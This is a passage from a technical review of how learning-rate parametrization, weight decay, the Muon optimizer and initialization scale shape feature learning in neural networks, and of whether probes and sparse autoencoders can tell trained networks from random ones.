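Under plain muP, the best learning rate has not always transferred across widths in modern language models. *u-μP* (2024) attributes the good results in *Tensor Programs V* partly to an unusual setup, with a constant learning rate and many passes over the same data. In a standard Llama-style setup, the best learning rate under muP drifted with width. Removing the trainable parameters from the normalization layers and using a different form of weight decay restored transfer.

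Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the usual implementation of AdamW, the step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient. The form that restored transfer, independent weight decay, keeps the product ηλ fixed when muP lowers η for a wider model. Kosson and colleagues investigated why this matters so much. For a single layer with weights W and outputs Y, they write

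‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = r · ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖,

where r, the alignment ratio, compares how well the update lines up with the layer's inputs and how well the existing weights do. With random weights and an update from one example, r is about √n for a layer with n inputs. If the layer becomes 16 times wider, r is four times larger, so muP reduces the relative weight update to a quarter. For Adam, this means dividing the learning rate by 16.

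They trained Llama-style models of different widths with AdamW, including a billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, and measured r during training. It quickly fell to about 1 at every width. After that, the wide and narrow models needed the same relative weight update to change their features at the same rate, so muP's reduction of that update for the wide model was a mistake.

Part of the reason is the batch size. An update averages the gradients of many tokens, so its effect on one token includes interference from all the others. If the gradients are uncorrelated, the interference is about √(B/n) times as large as the token's own contribution, where B is the number of tokens in the batch and n is the number of inputs to the layer. The batches held 1,048,576 tokens and no layer had more than 6,144 inputs, which gives a ratio of at least 13. Early in training, the gradients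 are strongly correlated and the update behaves more like one from a single example, so muP's assumption holds briefly. The weights also come to consist mostly of recent updates, so they may line up with the inputs about as well as new updates do.

Weight decay corrects the mistake. After enough steps, the growth from updates balances the shrinkage from decay, and the relative update settles at a size proportional to √(ηλ). In the model that is 16 times wider, the two forms of weight decay have these effects:

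| | Learning rate | Decay coefficient | Relative weight update late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weight decay | η/16 | λ | 1/4 |
| Independent weight decay | η/16 | 16λ | unchanged |

Only the second version kept the rate of feature change the same across widths, and it also gave much better learning-rate transfer. It overrides muP's scaling for most of training, leaving only an initial period of smaller updates, which Kosson and colleagues describe as an extra warm-up. They replaced muP's scaling with an explicit exponential warm-up and again got good transfer, although this took some tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. A linear warm-up, even over half the run, did not work as well.

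To judge how a model's features moved during training, readers therefore need to know the form of weight decay, the warm-up and the batch size, as well as whether the run used muP. With standard weight decay, a wide model's features change more slowly late in training than a narrow model's, even when both follow muP's rules, whereas with independent decay they change at similar rates. The name "muP" can also refer to different initializations. Kosson and colleagues use it for standard initial weights combined with muP's learning rates, without muP's smaller output weights or its change to attention.

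Kosson and colleagues measured alignment differently from Haas and colleagues, which may explain why their result seems to conflict with the Haas finding that alignment barely depends on width. Kosson and colleagues compared single updates using the total size of all their entries, which gives a low alignment when an update spreads over many directions. Haas and colleagues measured the accumulated change since initialization with a norm based on the direction the matrix stretches most. They warn that the measure based on total size can confuse alignment with the number of directions. The two results can both hold if updates spread over more directions during training while the strongest direction stays aligned with the activations.

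Weight decay is another reason to doubt that these models are lazy. Kosson and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.004 and a decay coefficient of 0.1 in one run. With these values, weight decay multiplies the weights by 0.9996 at each step. After 10,000 such steps, less than 2% of the starting weights remain, and the rest of each matrix comes from training updates. A linear approximation around the starting weights is unlikely to describe such a model.

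### Muon changes which features a network learns

Two models trained in the rich regime can still learn different features from the same data. A parametrization rescales each layer's update as a whole, whereas the Muon optimizer strengthens the weak directions within each update relative to the strong ones.

Dragutinović and colleagues start with linear networks, where the effect is easy to calculate. Gradient descent from small starting weights learns the components of the data one after another, strongest first, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same speed.

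Another experiment used convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits. Each training image also contained one bright pixel whose position depended on the digit, so a network could classify the images by shape, by pixel or by both. Testing the networks on images where the pixel and the shape indicated different digits showed which one each network used. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) mostly classified by shape, while the one trained with Muon mostly classified by pixel.

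The result depended on the pixel's brightness. A faint pixel was the weaker feature, so SGD learned the shape first and largely ignored the pixel for a long time. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature, SGD learned it first, and Muon did better on images without it. Neither optimizer reliably avoids misleading features. A researcher who finds a shape detector in one network also can't assume that the other network relies on it equally.

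In a second experiment, SGD and simplified Muon produced different internal structures in a linear network. The network had seven input layers and seven output layers, all connected through one shared hidden layer. Every input-output pair required the same simple mapping, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs. After SGD, the network also gave correct answers on the other 35, and its hidden layer used about four directions, which matches the dimension of the task. After simplified Muon, the network fit the training pairs perfectly but generalized poorly, and its hidden layer used many more directions.

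Ruan and colleagues report more favorable results for Muon. They trained image classifiers with Muon, Adam and SGD, and GPT-2-style language models of 124 and 354 million parameters with Muon and Adam, keeping the architecture, data and training budget the same across optimizers. The Muon models handled corrupted images and text better and adapted better to new tasks. Linear probes on their activations separated the correct answer from the alternatives by larger margins at nearly every layer. The activations also had a higher effective rank, meaning that they were spread more evenly over different directions.

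Both groups found that Muon spreads what a network learns over more directions. This accompanied memorization in the seven-input network and better transfer in the larger models. Dragutinović and colleagues also mostly compare Muon with SGD, whereas language model developers usually choose between Muon and AdamW. In work on model internals, a larger probe margin or a higher effective rank in one model may therefore come from its optimizer.

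The advantage in transfer may not hold at every scale. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that the amount of pretraining data reverses the gap between the two optimizers. It covers models of 30 to 600 million parameters, with one size trained on amounts of data ranging from 5 to 2,560 tokens per parameter. Ruan and colleagues trained their language models on at least twice the data recommended by a common rule for efficient training, but they did not vary the amount as widely.

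### Differences within a single model

Word embeddings, a language model's input layer, show how much layers can differ. *Optimal Embedding Learning Rate in LLMs* (Hayou and Liu, 2025) points out that muP's theory keeps the vocabulary size fixed as the width n grows, although in practice the vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. A token's embedding also receives a gradient only from text that contains the token. The paper's analysis of a simplified linear model suggests that with a large vocabulary, the ratio of the embedding learning rate to the hidden-layer learning rate should grow as √n, whereas it grows as n under muP and stays at 1 under SP.

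If the width grows from 256 to 4,096, the ratio of the embedding learning rate to the hidden-layer learning rate would rise by a factor of 4 under Hayou and Liu's rule, by 16 under muP and not at all under SP. In their tests with a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the best embedding rate fell as the width grew, whereas muP says it should stay constant. Setting the ratio to about √n, where n is the width, also improved pretraining of a billion-parameter model. If Hayou and Liu are right, muP trains the embeddings of wide models too fast relative to the hidden layers, and SP trains them too slowly. Rare tokens get less informative updates than common ones under all of these rules, so rows of the same embedding matrix may differ in how well they are trained.

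Developers who use Muon often deliberately train different parts of a model with different optimizers. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese language models, reports Muon for the attention and feed-forward weights and AdamW for the embeddings and normalization layers. Its developers chose this combination after a pilot run on about 25 billion tokens, in which the gradients fluctuated less than with AdamW alone. The study of digits and pixels suggests that the choice of optimizer could affect which features the hidden layers learn.

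Some recipes also change between phases of training. Attention scores tend to grow under Muon, and *Motif 3* describes limiting them with QK-Clip, which checks the largest score in each attention head every ten steps and shrinks the head's query and key weights if that score exceeds a threshold. The threshold was 100 in the main phase of pretraining and 200 in a later phase on long texts. Rules for how updates scale with width do not account for this direct change to the weights.

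The evidence supports feature learning in the hidden layers of models trained with SP and with muP, and Muon models clearly learn features too. However, the detailed measurements of how updates scale with width come from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, while Kimi K2 has a trillion, with 32 billion active for each token. We are less certain how much each part of such a large model learns. That may depend on the size of the initial weights, and the blocks of a very deep model can become nearly linear unless their multipliers shrink fast enough with depth.

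## What does the regime change inside a network?

Even if all current language models learn features, they may learn different ones, or learn them in different layers, because the size of the starting weights also matters. The best evidence comes from experiments that change the starting weights or the output scale while keeping the data and architecture the same. Most use small networks and artificial tasks, but the largest cover language models with up to about 3 billion parameters.

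### Moving the learning between layers

Changing a network's output scale can move it between lazy and rich training. So can changing the size of the first layer's weights relative to the last layer's, which Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) studied in *Get rich quick*. In a two-layer ReLU network, neuron i adds aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x) to the output. Dividing wᵢ by 10 and multiplying aᵢ by 10 leaves this contribution unchanged but changes how the neuron learns, because the gradient for wᵢ is proportional to aᵢ and the gradient for aᵢ is proportional to the length of wᵢ. The hidden weights are now 10 times smaller and their gradient steps are 10 times larger, so relative to their size they change 100 times faster, while the output weight changes 100 times more slowly.

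Training does not even this out. Let g be the sum of the inputs on which the neuron is active, each weighted by its error. A small gradient step changes aᵢ by −η_a wᵢ·g and wᵢ by −η_w aᵢ g, where η_a and η_w are the two layers' learning rates. The quantity

δᵢ = η_w aᵢ² − η_a ‖wᵢ‖²

then stays constant, since both terms change by −2 η_a η_w aᵢ (wᵢ·g). If δᵢ is well above zero, the first layer learns faster, which Kunin and colleagues call an upstream start. If it is well below zero, the last layer learns faster, and the start is downstream.

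This imbalance is separate from the difference between the NTK and mean-field parametrizations. Kunin and colleagues point out that both give the same distribution of δᵢ, with an average of zero. SP uses one learning rate, so the sign of δᵢ depends on aᵢ² − ‖wᵢ‖². At width n, aᵢ² starts near 1/n and ‖wᵢ‖² starts near 1, so a wide two-layer SP network instead starts downstream. This fits the finding of Chen and colleagues that the first layer of a wide SP network barely learns.

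A small output scale normally produces rich training but does not guarantee it. Kunin and colleagues used a small scale to train 50 neurons to imitate a three-neuron teacher on 20 points in the plane. After an upstream start, the weight vectors lined up with the teacher's directions. After a downstream start, they did not line up at all, because the network mostly reweighted the random features it began with.

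An upstream ReLU network moves its weights only a short distance, but its kernel changes a lot, because rotating a small wᵢ changes which inputs activate the neuron. Linear neurons don't switch on and off in this way, and in a single-neuron linear network an upstream start gives lazy training. Consistent with this account, when LeNet-5, an early image network, was trained on handwritten digits, the change in its kernel followed the change in which neurons were active more closely than it followed the distance the weights moved.

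Kunin and colleagues ran three more experiments to look for effects on what networks learn. In each, they divided the first layer's starting weights by a range of factors. If the network had no normalization layers, they also multiplied the last layer's weights by the same factor, so that every version computed the same function before training.

The first used a small residual network on CIFAR-10, with filters enlarged from 3×3 to 15×15 pixels and no weight decay. Smaller starting weights led to smoother filters that looked more like edge detectors, although all versions reached similar training and test accuracy. (The caption of a supporting plot labels the smooth filters with factors below 1, which would mean larger weights under the paper's definition, but the caption's wording and the main text both attribute them to small weights.) Learning rate may explain part of this. When normalization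 follows a filter, dividing the filter by 10 leaves the output unchanged but makes each gradient step 100 times larger relative to the weights, so raising that layer's learning rate might have a similar effect.

The second task has a hidden hierarchy. A class label expands into a pair of symbols, each symbol expands into another pair, and each of those expands once more to form a string of eight symbols. Each expansion can use any of four equivalent pairs. With 8 classes and 7 expansions per string, there are 8 × 4⁷ = 131,072 possible inputs. Kunin and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons on different fractions of these inputs, with six random seeds and factors from 0.03 to 10. The networks needed fewer examples when the first layer learned faster, and more when it learned slower.

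In the third, a one-layer transformer learned modular arithmetic. Networks on this task often show grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after they have fitted the training data. Several studies explain grokking as a switch from lazy to rich training. The embeddings hold less than 6% of the parameters, but shrinking their starting values let the network reach 99% accuracy on unseen sums in far fewer steps. Kunin and colleagues scaled these starting values by factors from 0.1 to 10 and varied the output scale from 0.5 to 1.5, using five random starts and at most 30,000 steps. Networks generalized soonest when they combined small initial embeddings with rich training.

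All these networks are small. The theory assumes tiny gradient steps. It extends to deep linear networks, but for nonlinear networks it covers only two layers. Adam rescales every gradient, so δᵢ does not stay constant when Adam is used.

### Composition or memorization

The size of the starting weights can also determine which of two algorithms a transformer learns from the same data. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024), Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained transformers on sequences containing a number between 20 and 99 followed by two instruction tokens. Token 1 means "add 5", token 2 "add 1", token 3 "subtract 2" and token 4 "subtract 8", so the correct answer for 30 followed by 1 and 2 is 36.

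Of the 16 ordered pairs of instructions, 14 followed these rules in training. The pair (3, 4) should subtract 10, but in the training data it subtracted 6. The pair (4, 3) never appeared in training. A transformer that has learned the four operations separately subtracts 10 when it meets (4, 3), which Zhang and colleagues call the inferential solution. A transformer that treats a pair and its reverse as the same subtracts 6, which is the symmetric solution.

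The starting weights of each layer had standard deviation d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to the layer. This γ is unrelated to the output scale. Setting γ = 0.5 gives the 1/fan-in variance used in SP, and larger values give smaller weights. With 1,024 inputs, the standard deviation is about 0.031 for γ = 0.5, 0.0039 for γ = 0.8 and 0.001 for γ = 1.

Networks with small starting weights tended to learn the inferential solution, and those with larger ones the symmetric solution. With very large weights, deep models failed even on new numbers with familiar pairs. Zhang and colleagues explain this by how much a network has to learn. The inferential solution needs four operations, while the symmetric one needs ten mappings, one for each unordered pair. A network that starts with small weights has to build up its capacity gradually and tends to find the simpler solution first, while one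 with large starting weights can fit the data with little change, as in the lazy regime.

The two solutions also look different inside a two-layer model:

| Part of the model | Inferential solution | Symmetric solution |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | Combines the number with each instruction separately | Combines the two instructions at the last position |
| Second attention layer | Brings both results to the last position | Brings the number to the last position |
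| Final vectors for inputs with the same answer | Nearly parallel | Mostly dissimilar |
| First-layer query weights | Clustered in a few directions | No obvious clusters |
| Number embeddings | Ordered in steps of 3 and 4 | No visible order |

The steps of 3 and 4 come from the task, since the difference between any two operations is a sum of 3s and 4s. In the inferential model, the vector at the first instruction's position also matched the result of that single operation, so a researcher tracing the computation could find an intermediate result there. In the symmetric model, the first layer merges the two instructions, so a search for the same intermediate result would probably fail.

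Zhang and colleagues tried nine learning rates for each setting and recorded the best accuracy for each of the two answers separately, averaged over three seeds. Their map therefore shows which solution a given starting scale can reach, but a single run may turn out differently. Within a certain range, higher learning rates and more weight decay also favored the inferential solution. A GPT-2 model showed the same trend over a narrower range of γ.

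Unlike the instruction task, the tests on established datasets don't isolate the effect of initialization, because the models being compared also differed in weight decay. On PrOntoQA (checking chains of reasoning), for example, one model had γ = 0.5 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, and the other had γ = 0.7 and a coefficient of 0.1. Small starting weights did better on PrOntoQA, SCAN (turning commands into actions) and COGS (turning sentences into representations of their meaning). On COGS with 20,000 training examples, both versions scored above 99% on ordinary test sentences but differed clearly on new combinations.

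### Small initialization in language models

In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the same exponent in ordinary pretraining. They trained models with 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens of web text, encyclopedia articles, code and mathematics. Raising γ from 0.5 to 1 lowered the loss at every size, but the improvement fell from about 0.05 for the smallest model to 0.003 for the largest. Judged by loss alone, initialization seems to matter little in large models.

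Hang and colleagues trace the decline to two features of the standard architecture. The first is RMSNorm, a normalization layer that divides activations by √(v + ε), where v is their mean square and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. At width 2,048, v starts at about 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ for γ = 0.5 and 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for γ = 1. The usual ε of 10⁻⁵ is negligible in the first case but about 40 times larger than v in the second, so the layer produces activations of size 0.15 instead of 1. The second is the attention sink, the tendency of transformers to direct much of their attention to the first token. The first token's average share of attention was 0.11 higher with small starting weights. Hang and colleagues countered this with gated attention, which lets the model turn down the output of each attention head.

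Both changes helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model much more when the starting weights were small:

| Change | Reduction in loss, γ = 0.5 | Reduction in loss, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ε lowered from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.038 |
| Gated attention added, with ε = 10⁻¹² | 0.004 | 0.047 |

With both in place, the advantage of small initialization persisted as the models grew, and Hang and colleagues estimate that it was equivalent to having about 79% more parameters. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 22.5% to 25.0%. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 2.7% to 7.6%, while its accuracy on SocialIQA, which tests everyday social reasoning, stayed at 40.2%. Two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, showed the same pattern. They had about 1.5 and 3 billion parameters in total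 and trained on 100 billion tokens.

The loss was lowest at γ = 1 and rose at larger values. Before training, the combined output of the transformer's blocks is about d^(1−γ) times the size of the token embedding, where d is the width. At width 2,048, this ratio is about 45 for γ = 0.5, 1 for γ = 1 and 0.02 for γ = 1.5. At γ = 1.5, the blocks barely affect the embedding, and the network begins close to a function that returns its input.

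The weight matrices also developed differently. Hang and colleagues tracked the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It roughly counts the directions in which the matrix acts strongly. With γ = 1, the stable rank of the first layer's query weights dropped steeply early in training and then climbed. With γ = 0.5, it started high and declined slowly. The early drop resembles the clustered query weights in the instruction task, so the effect also occurs outside toy models. It would also affect checkpoint studies, since two models with the same architecture and data can have very different weight structure early in training.

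This comparison is probably not between a lazy model and a rich one, because models with standard starting weights also learn features. γ = 1 also differs from muP, which gives only the output layer such small weights. The learning rate may also confound the comparison. Hang and colleagues list one peak rate for each model size, 0.0002 for the largest. Adam changes each weight by roughly that amount per step, which is about 1% of a typical starting weight at γ = 0.5 and about 40% at γ = 1. The updates therefore outweigh the random starting weights much sooner at γ = 1, and tuning the learning rate separately might give the standard model some of the same benefit.

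### Neurons and directions shared by several features

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Superposition is a common explanation, but random initialization can also make neurons polysemantic, even when every feature could have its own dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with at least as many neurons as features. By chance, the initial weights favor the same neuron for several features, and noise or regularization that encourages sparse activity can keep those features on that neuron.

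*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that a constant fraction of the feature collisions introduced by random initialization can always result in polysemantic neurons, even when neurons outnumber features. As a rough illustration, if 1,000 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about 26% of the neurons would end up with two or more. Shi and colleagues add that a neuron can respond to several features even when the features' directions are perpendicular, if those directions do not line up with individual neurons. So counting polysemantic neurons does not show that a network is short of dimensions.

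The starting weights can also push a network the other way. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 features from a 64-dimensional mixture, with an average of eight features active at a time. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of single-feature neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one dedicated neuron, and another five had two.

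The single-feature neurons had negative biases. A bias is a constant added before the ReLU, and a negative one prevents weak interference from other features from activating the neuron. When Jermyn and colleagues started all the biases near −1, training produced mostly single-feature solutions at every learning rate they tried. No neuron was active at first, so they had to apply weight decay to the biases during the first half of training to bring them back toward zero. On a second task, which required absolute values, starting with negative biases worked reliably only with a high learning rate or less weight decay. The evidence for this method comes only from toy models.

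Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) showed in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that weight decay can control superposition. Their network compresses many features into a few dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each feature has its own vector in the compressed space, and they count it as represented if the vector is longer than 1/2. They used 1,000 features, widths from 10 to 100 and decay coefficients from −1 to 1, where a negative coefficient pulls every vector toward length 1. With strong decay, the network represented about as many features as it had dimensions, or roughly 5% of them at width 50. With weak or negative decay, it represented nearly all of them, using overlapping vectors. Rare features disappear first, presumably because decay shrinks the vectors at every step and a rare feature seldom produces a gradient that would lengthen its vector again.

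Under weak superposition, the loss comes mostly from features the network doesn't represent, so how fast it falls with width depends on how common those features are. Under strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps between feature vectors. The average squared overlap falls as 1/m, where m is the width, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss unless a few features are far more common than the rest.

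Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the output matrix as the feature's vector. Squared overlaps between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are in strong superposition. Shi and colleagues are more cautious because the measurements support one interpretation of the output matrix but do not explain how loss falls with size in the rest of the network.

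In language models, superposition's link to weight decay is less certain than its link to width. The toy model used a decay coefficient of 0.1 for weak superposition, and Kosson and colleagues used the same coefficient for a Llama-style language model. The language model output matrices that Liu and colleagues examined look strongly superposed, even though language models do not use negative decay. Liu and colleagues leave the reason open but suggest that the cross-entropy loss may contribute. The coefficient at which superposition weakens in the toy model therefore does not carry over to language models. Decay is still worth checking when comparing models of different widths, because muP with independent weight decay raises the coefficient as width grows.

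### Why more feature learning is not always better

Rich training can help networks find structure, but the richest training is not always the best. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* showed this on handwritten digits, and Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, found the same in larger image networks. They multiplied the network's output by a constant c and divided the learning rate by c, so a smaller c means stronger feature learning. They trained four networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, until each classified more than 99% of its training images correctly.

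Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate c in all four. In one network, the best result rose from 53.57% at the default c = 1 to 59.76% at c = 1/16, then fell at smaller values, where training is richer. The default was too lazy for this task. On generated pictures of dogs, the choice of c mattered more when the pictures varied in more ways.

Yeom and colleagues explain the peak by how neurons align while the output is still close to zero. All the examples in a class then have about the same influence on a neuron, so the neurons turn toward a shared direction before the loss falls much. With very strong feature learning, they align too closely with that direction, which depends on the particular training sample, and generalization suffers. With weak feature learning, the network overfits as a lazy network does. The proof covers two-layer networks that separate two clusters of points, so this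 is only a plausible explanation for the image networks.

Features can also change a great deal without becoming useful. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) trained networks on correctly labeled data and on the same data with shuffled labels, which leave nothing general to learn. They measured the strength of feature learning by how much the empirical NTK changed during training. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, this measure did not distinguish correct labels from shuffled ones. On an artificial task, the kernel changed more with correct labels once there were about 3,000 training examples. Multiplying the output by 100 removed that difference, and they report that it had little effect on test error.

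Feature dimensionality, a measure of superposition, had the same weakness. It is the share of a dimension that a feature has to itself, from 0 to 1. Göring and colleagues computed it for four-layer networks trained on 20,000 examples of the artificial task. The test loss was 0.0000002 with correct labels and 6.4 with shuffled ones, but the values in the final layer did not reliably show which network had generalized. They also depended strongly on the output scale, so two networks that have learned the task equally well can differ on this measure because the experimenter scaled their outputs differently. Training a second copy on shuffled labels to check whether a measurement reflects the task takes little compute for a small network, but for a large language model it would require a second pretraining run.

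## Can sparse autoencoders and probes tell learned features from random ones?

A lazily trained network's features stay almost random. If a probe or SAE also finds interpretable structure in random features, then finding such structure in a trained network doesn't by itself show that training produced it. Researchers have therefore tested both tools on networks with random weights.

### Why a probe can succeed on random features

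A linear probe with two possible answers computes a weighted sum of the activations and answers yes if the sum is positive. Suppose it has to fit N inputs whose activation vectors lie in d dimensions and are in general position, meaning that no d or fewer of them are linearly dependent. Cover's counting theorem gives the number of yes-no labelings that such a rule can produce:

C(N, d) = 2 · Σₖ (N−1 choose k), with k running from 0 to d−1.

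N inputs have 2ᴺ possible labelings. If N is at most d, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and the formula gives 2ᴺ, so the probe can fit any labels. If N = 2d, the sum includes exactly the first half of the coefficients, and because the coefficients are symmetric, the probe can fit half of all labelings. In two dimensions, it can label two points in all 4 ways, four points in 8 of 16 ways and six points in 12 of 64. In a layer with 1,000 neurons, it can fit any labels on 1,000 inputs, half of all labelings of 2,000 inputs and practically none of the labelings of 3,000.

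This count doesn't depend on training. Random nonlinear neurons even help a probe separate inputs, because they spread the inputs over more dimensions. For example, if XOR's two inputs are coded as +1 or −1, they give four points in the plane, and no straight line separates the two classes. After a layer with enough random ReLU neurons, the four activation vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear probe can fit XOR or any other labeling of the four points.

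A probe with few training examples can fit even arbitrary labels, so high accuracy on those examples is weak evidence. Accuracy on held-out inputs is better evidence, because a probe fitted to arbitrary labels will do no better than chance on new inputs. But held-out accuracy shows only that the activations carry information about the label, which may come straight from the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tested a simple probe on the activations of BERT, an early language model, with random weights. The probe predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews with nontrivial accuracy under cross-validation, which tests a probe on sentences it was not fitted to. This is probably because a random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence partly records which words occurred.

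Results from a trained network should be compared with results from the same network before training, because in the NTK limit a linear probe would do equally well on both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used randomized networks as the baseline for standard probing analyses. Some findings disappeared, and the remaining effects were much smaller.

A control task tests the probe rather than the network. The experimenter gives every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trains the probe to predict it, which the probe can do only by memorizing words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 95% on parts of speech and 90% on the control would have a selectivity of only 5 points, and most of its success could come from memorization. High selectivity doesn't show that training created the feature, because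 a simple probe on a randomly initialized network may be selective too.

Some random-label checks are weaker than this. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to multiple-choice questions. An attention probe, which combines activations from many tokens, reached 88% accuracy, against 32% for a linear probe. A probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, which the paper takes as a sign that the attention probe reads out information without doing extra computation of its own. However, random labels on separate questions have no pattern to learn, so even a very powerful probe would fail on new questions. A word-level control task is a stronger check because the same words recur in the test data, so a probe that can memorize their labels can succeed, which reveals its capacity to memorize.

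### SAEs on transformers with random weights

SAEs need no labels, but they face a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on five versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
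| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomized, with embeddings | Random, matching the trained mean and variance | Random, matching each trained matrix's mean and variance |
| Re-randomized, without embeddings | Trained | Random, matching each trained matrix's mean and variance |
| Step 0 | Original starting values | Original starting values |
| Control | A new random vector each time a token appears | Trained |

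They used 100 million tokens of web text for each SAE and sampled 100 of its latents. A latent is one entry in the SAE's dictionary, with a direction and a rule for when it is active. For each latent, a language model read passages that activated it and wrote an explanation. In the main test, called fuzzing, the language model saw new passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the latent was active on those tokens. In a second test, called detection, it had to pick out the passages that activated the latent.

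For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in the smallest models. Explained variance (the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces) and the cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions were broadly similar for trained and random versions. Another common metric measures how much a model's predictions worsen when SAE reconstructions replace its activations. It isn't informative here because a random transformer predicts badly with or without the replacement.

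The re-randomized models resembled the trained ones more closely than the step-0 models did, especially in the total size of the SAE activations in large models. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changed the size of the weights and re-randomizing preserved that change. An untrained network may therefore be too easy a baseline. How easy it is may also depend on the parametrization, which sets the starting weights.

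Heap and colleagues found that one measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. This was the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which is zero if the latent responds to a single token and rises as it responds to more. In the trained models, entropy increased with depth. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not increase in this way. One latent in layer 20 of a random 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark", yet its automated explanation described nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Latents in random models that responded to many tokens tended to have poor explanations. Only the trained model also had such latents with accurate explanations.

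Random transformers can produce single-token latents because language is already sparse, since each passage contains few of the possible words and concepts. If an input is x = Dz, where z has few nonzero entries and the columns of D are feature directions, then a random matrix W turns it into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z the same, so an SAE can still look for its sparse entries. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random networks make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect dominates in transformers. Superposition in activations can therefore come from the data as well as from training, and it also depends on initialization and weight decay.

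Trained and random networks are sometimes easier to distinguish. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which automated interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and another study in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare or correspond to a particular input token. A task whose concepts are not already visible in the input is probably a better test of whether an SAE finds learned features.

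These experiments used random networks, which compute nothing useful, rather than lazily trained ones. An SAE should have even more trouble detecting what training changed in a lazy network. If training alters the activations by 1% of their size, the change accounts for only about one ten-thousandth of their squared length, so an SAE could miss it entirely and still reconstruct the activations almost perfectly. This argument does not directly apply to methods that find features in the empirical NTK, because they use gradients instead of activations.

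### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but made parts of the SAE random. They first tested SAEs on artificial 100-dimensional data built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

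The next experiments used activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. An SAE's encoder computes how active each latent is, and its decoder holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values. In a third version, they let the decoder directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random start at 0.8 or more. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

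| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Decoder random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most informative latents. Causal editing means changing latents so that the model alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.88 for the SAE whose decoder is near its random initialization and 0.90 for the fully trained one.

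Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but their main comparison uses the best baseline for each metric. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. Across all their models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each comparison used three seeds.

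The causal editing results for Llama-3-8B are less informative than those in the table. The score averages two parts, whether the chosen fact changed and whether the others stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about one half. One frozen SAE that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, while the fully trained SAE of the same type scored only 0.527.

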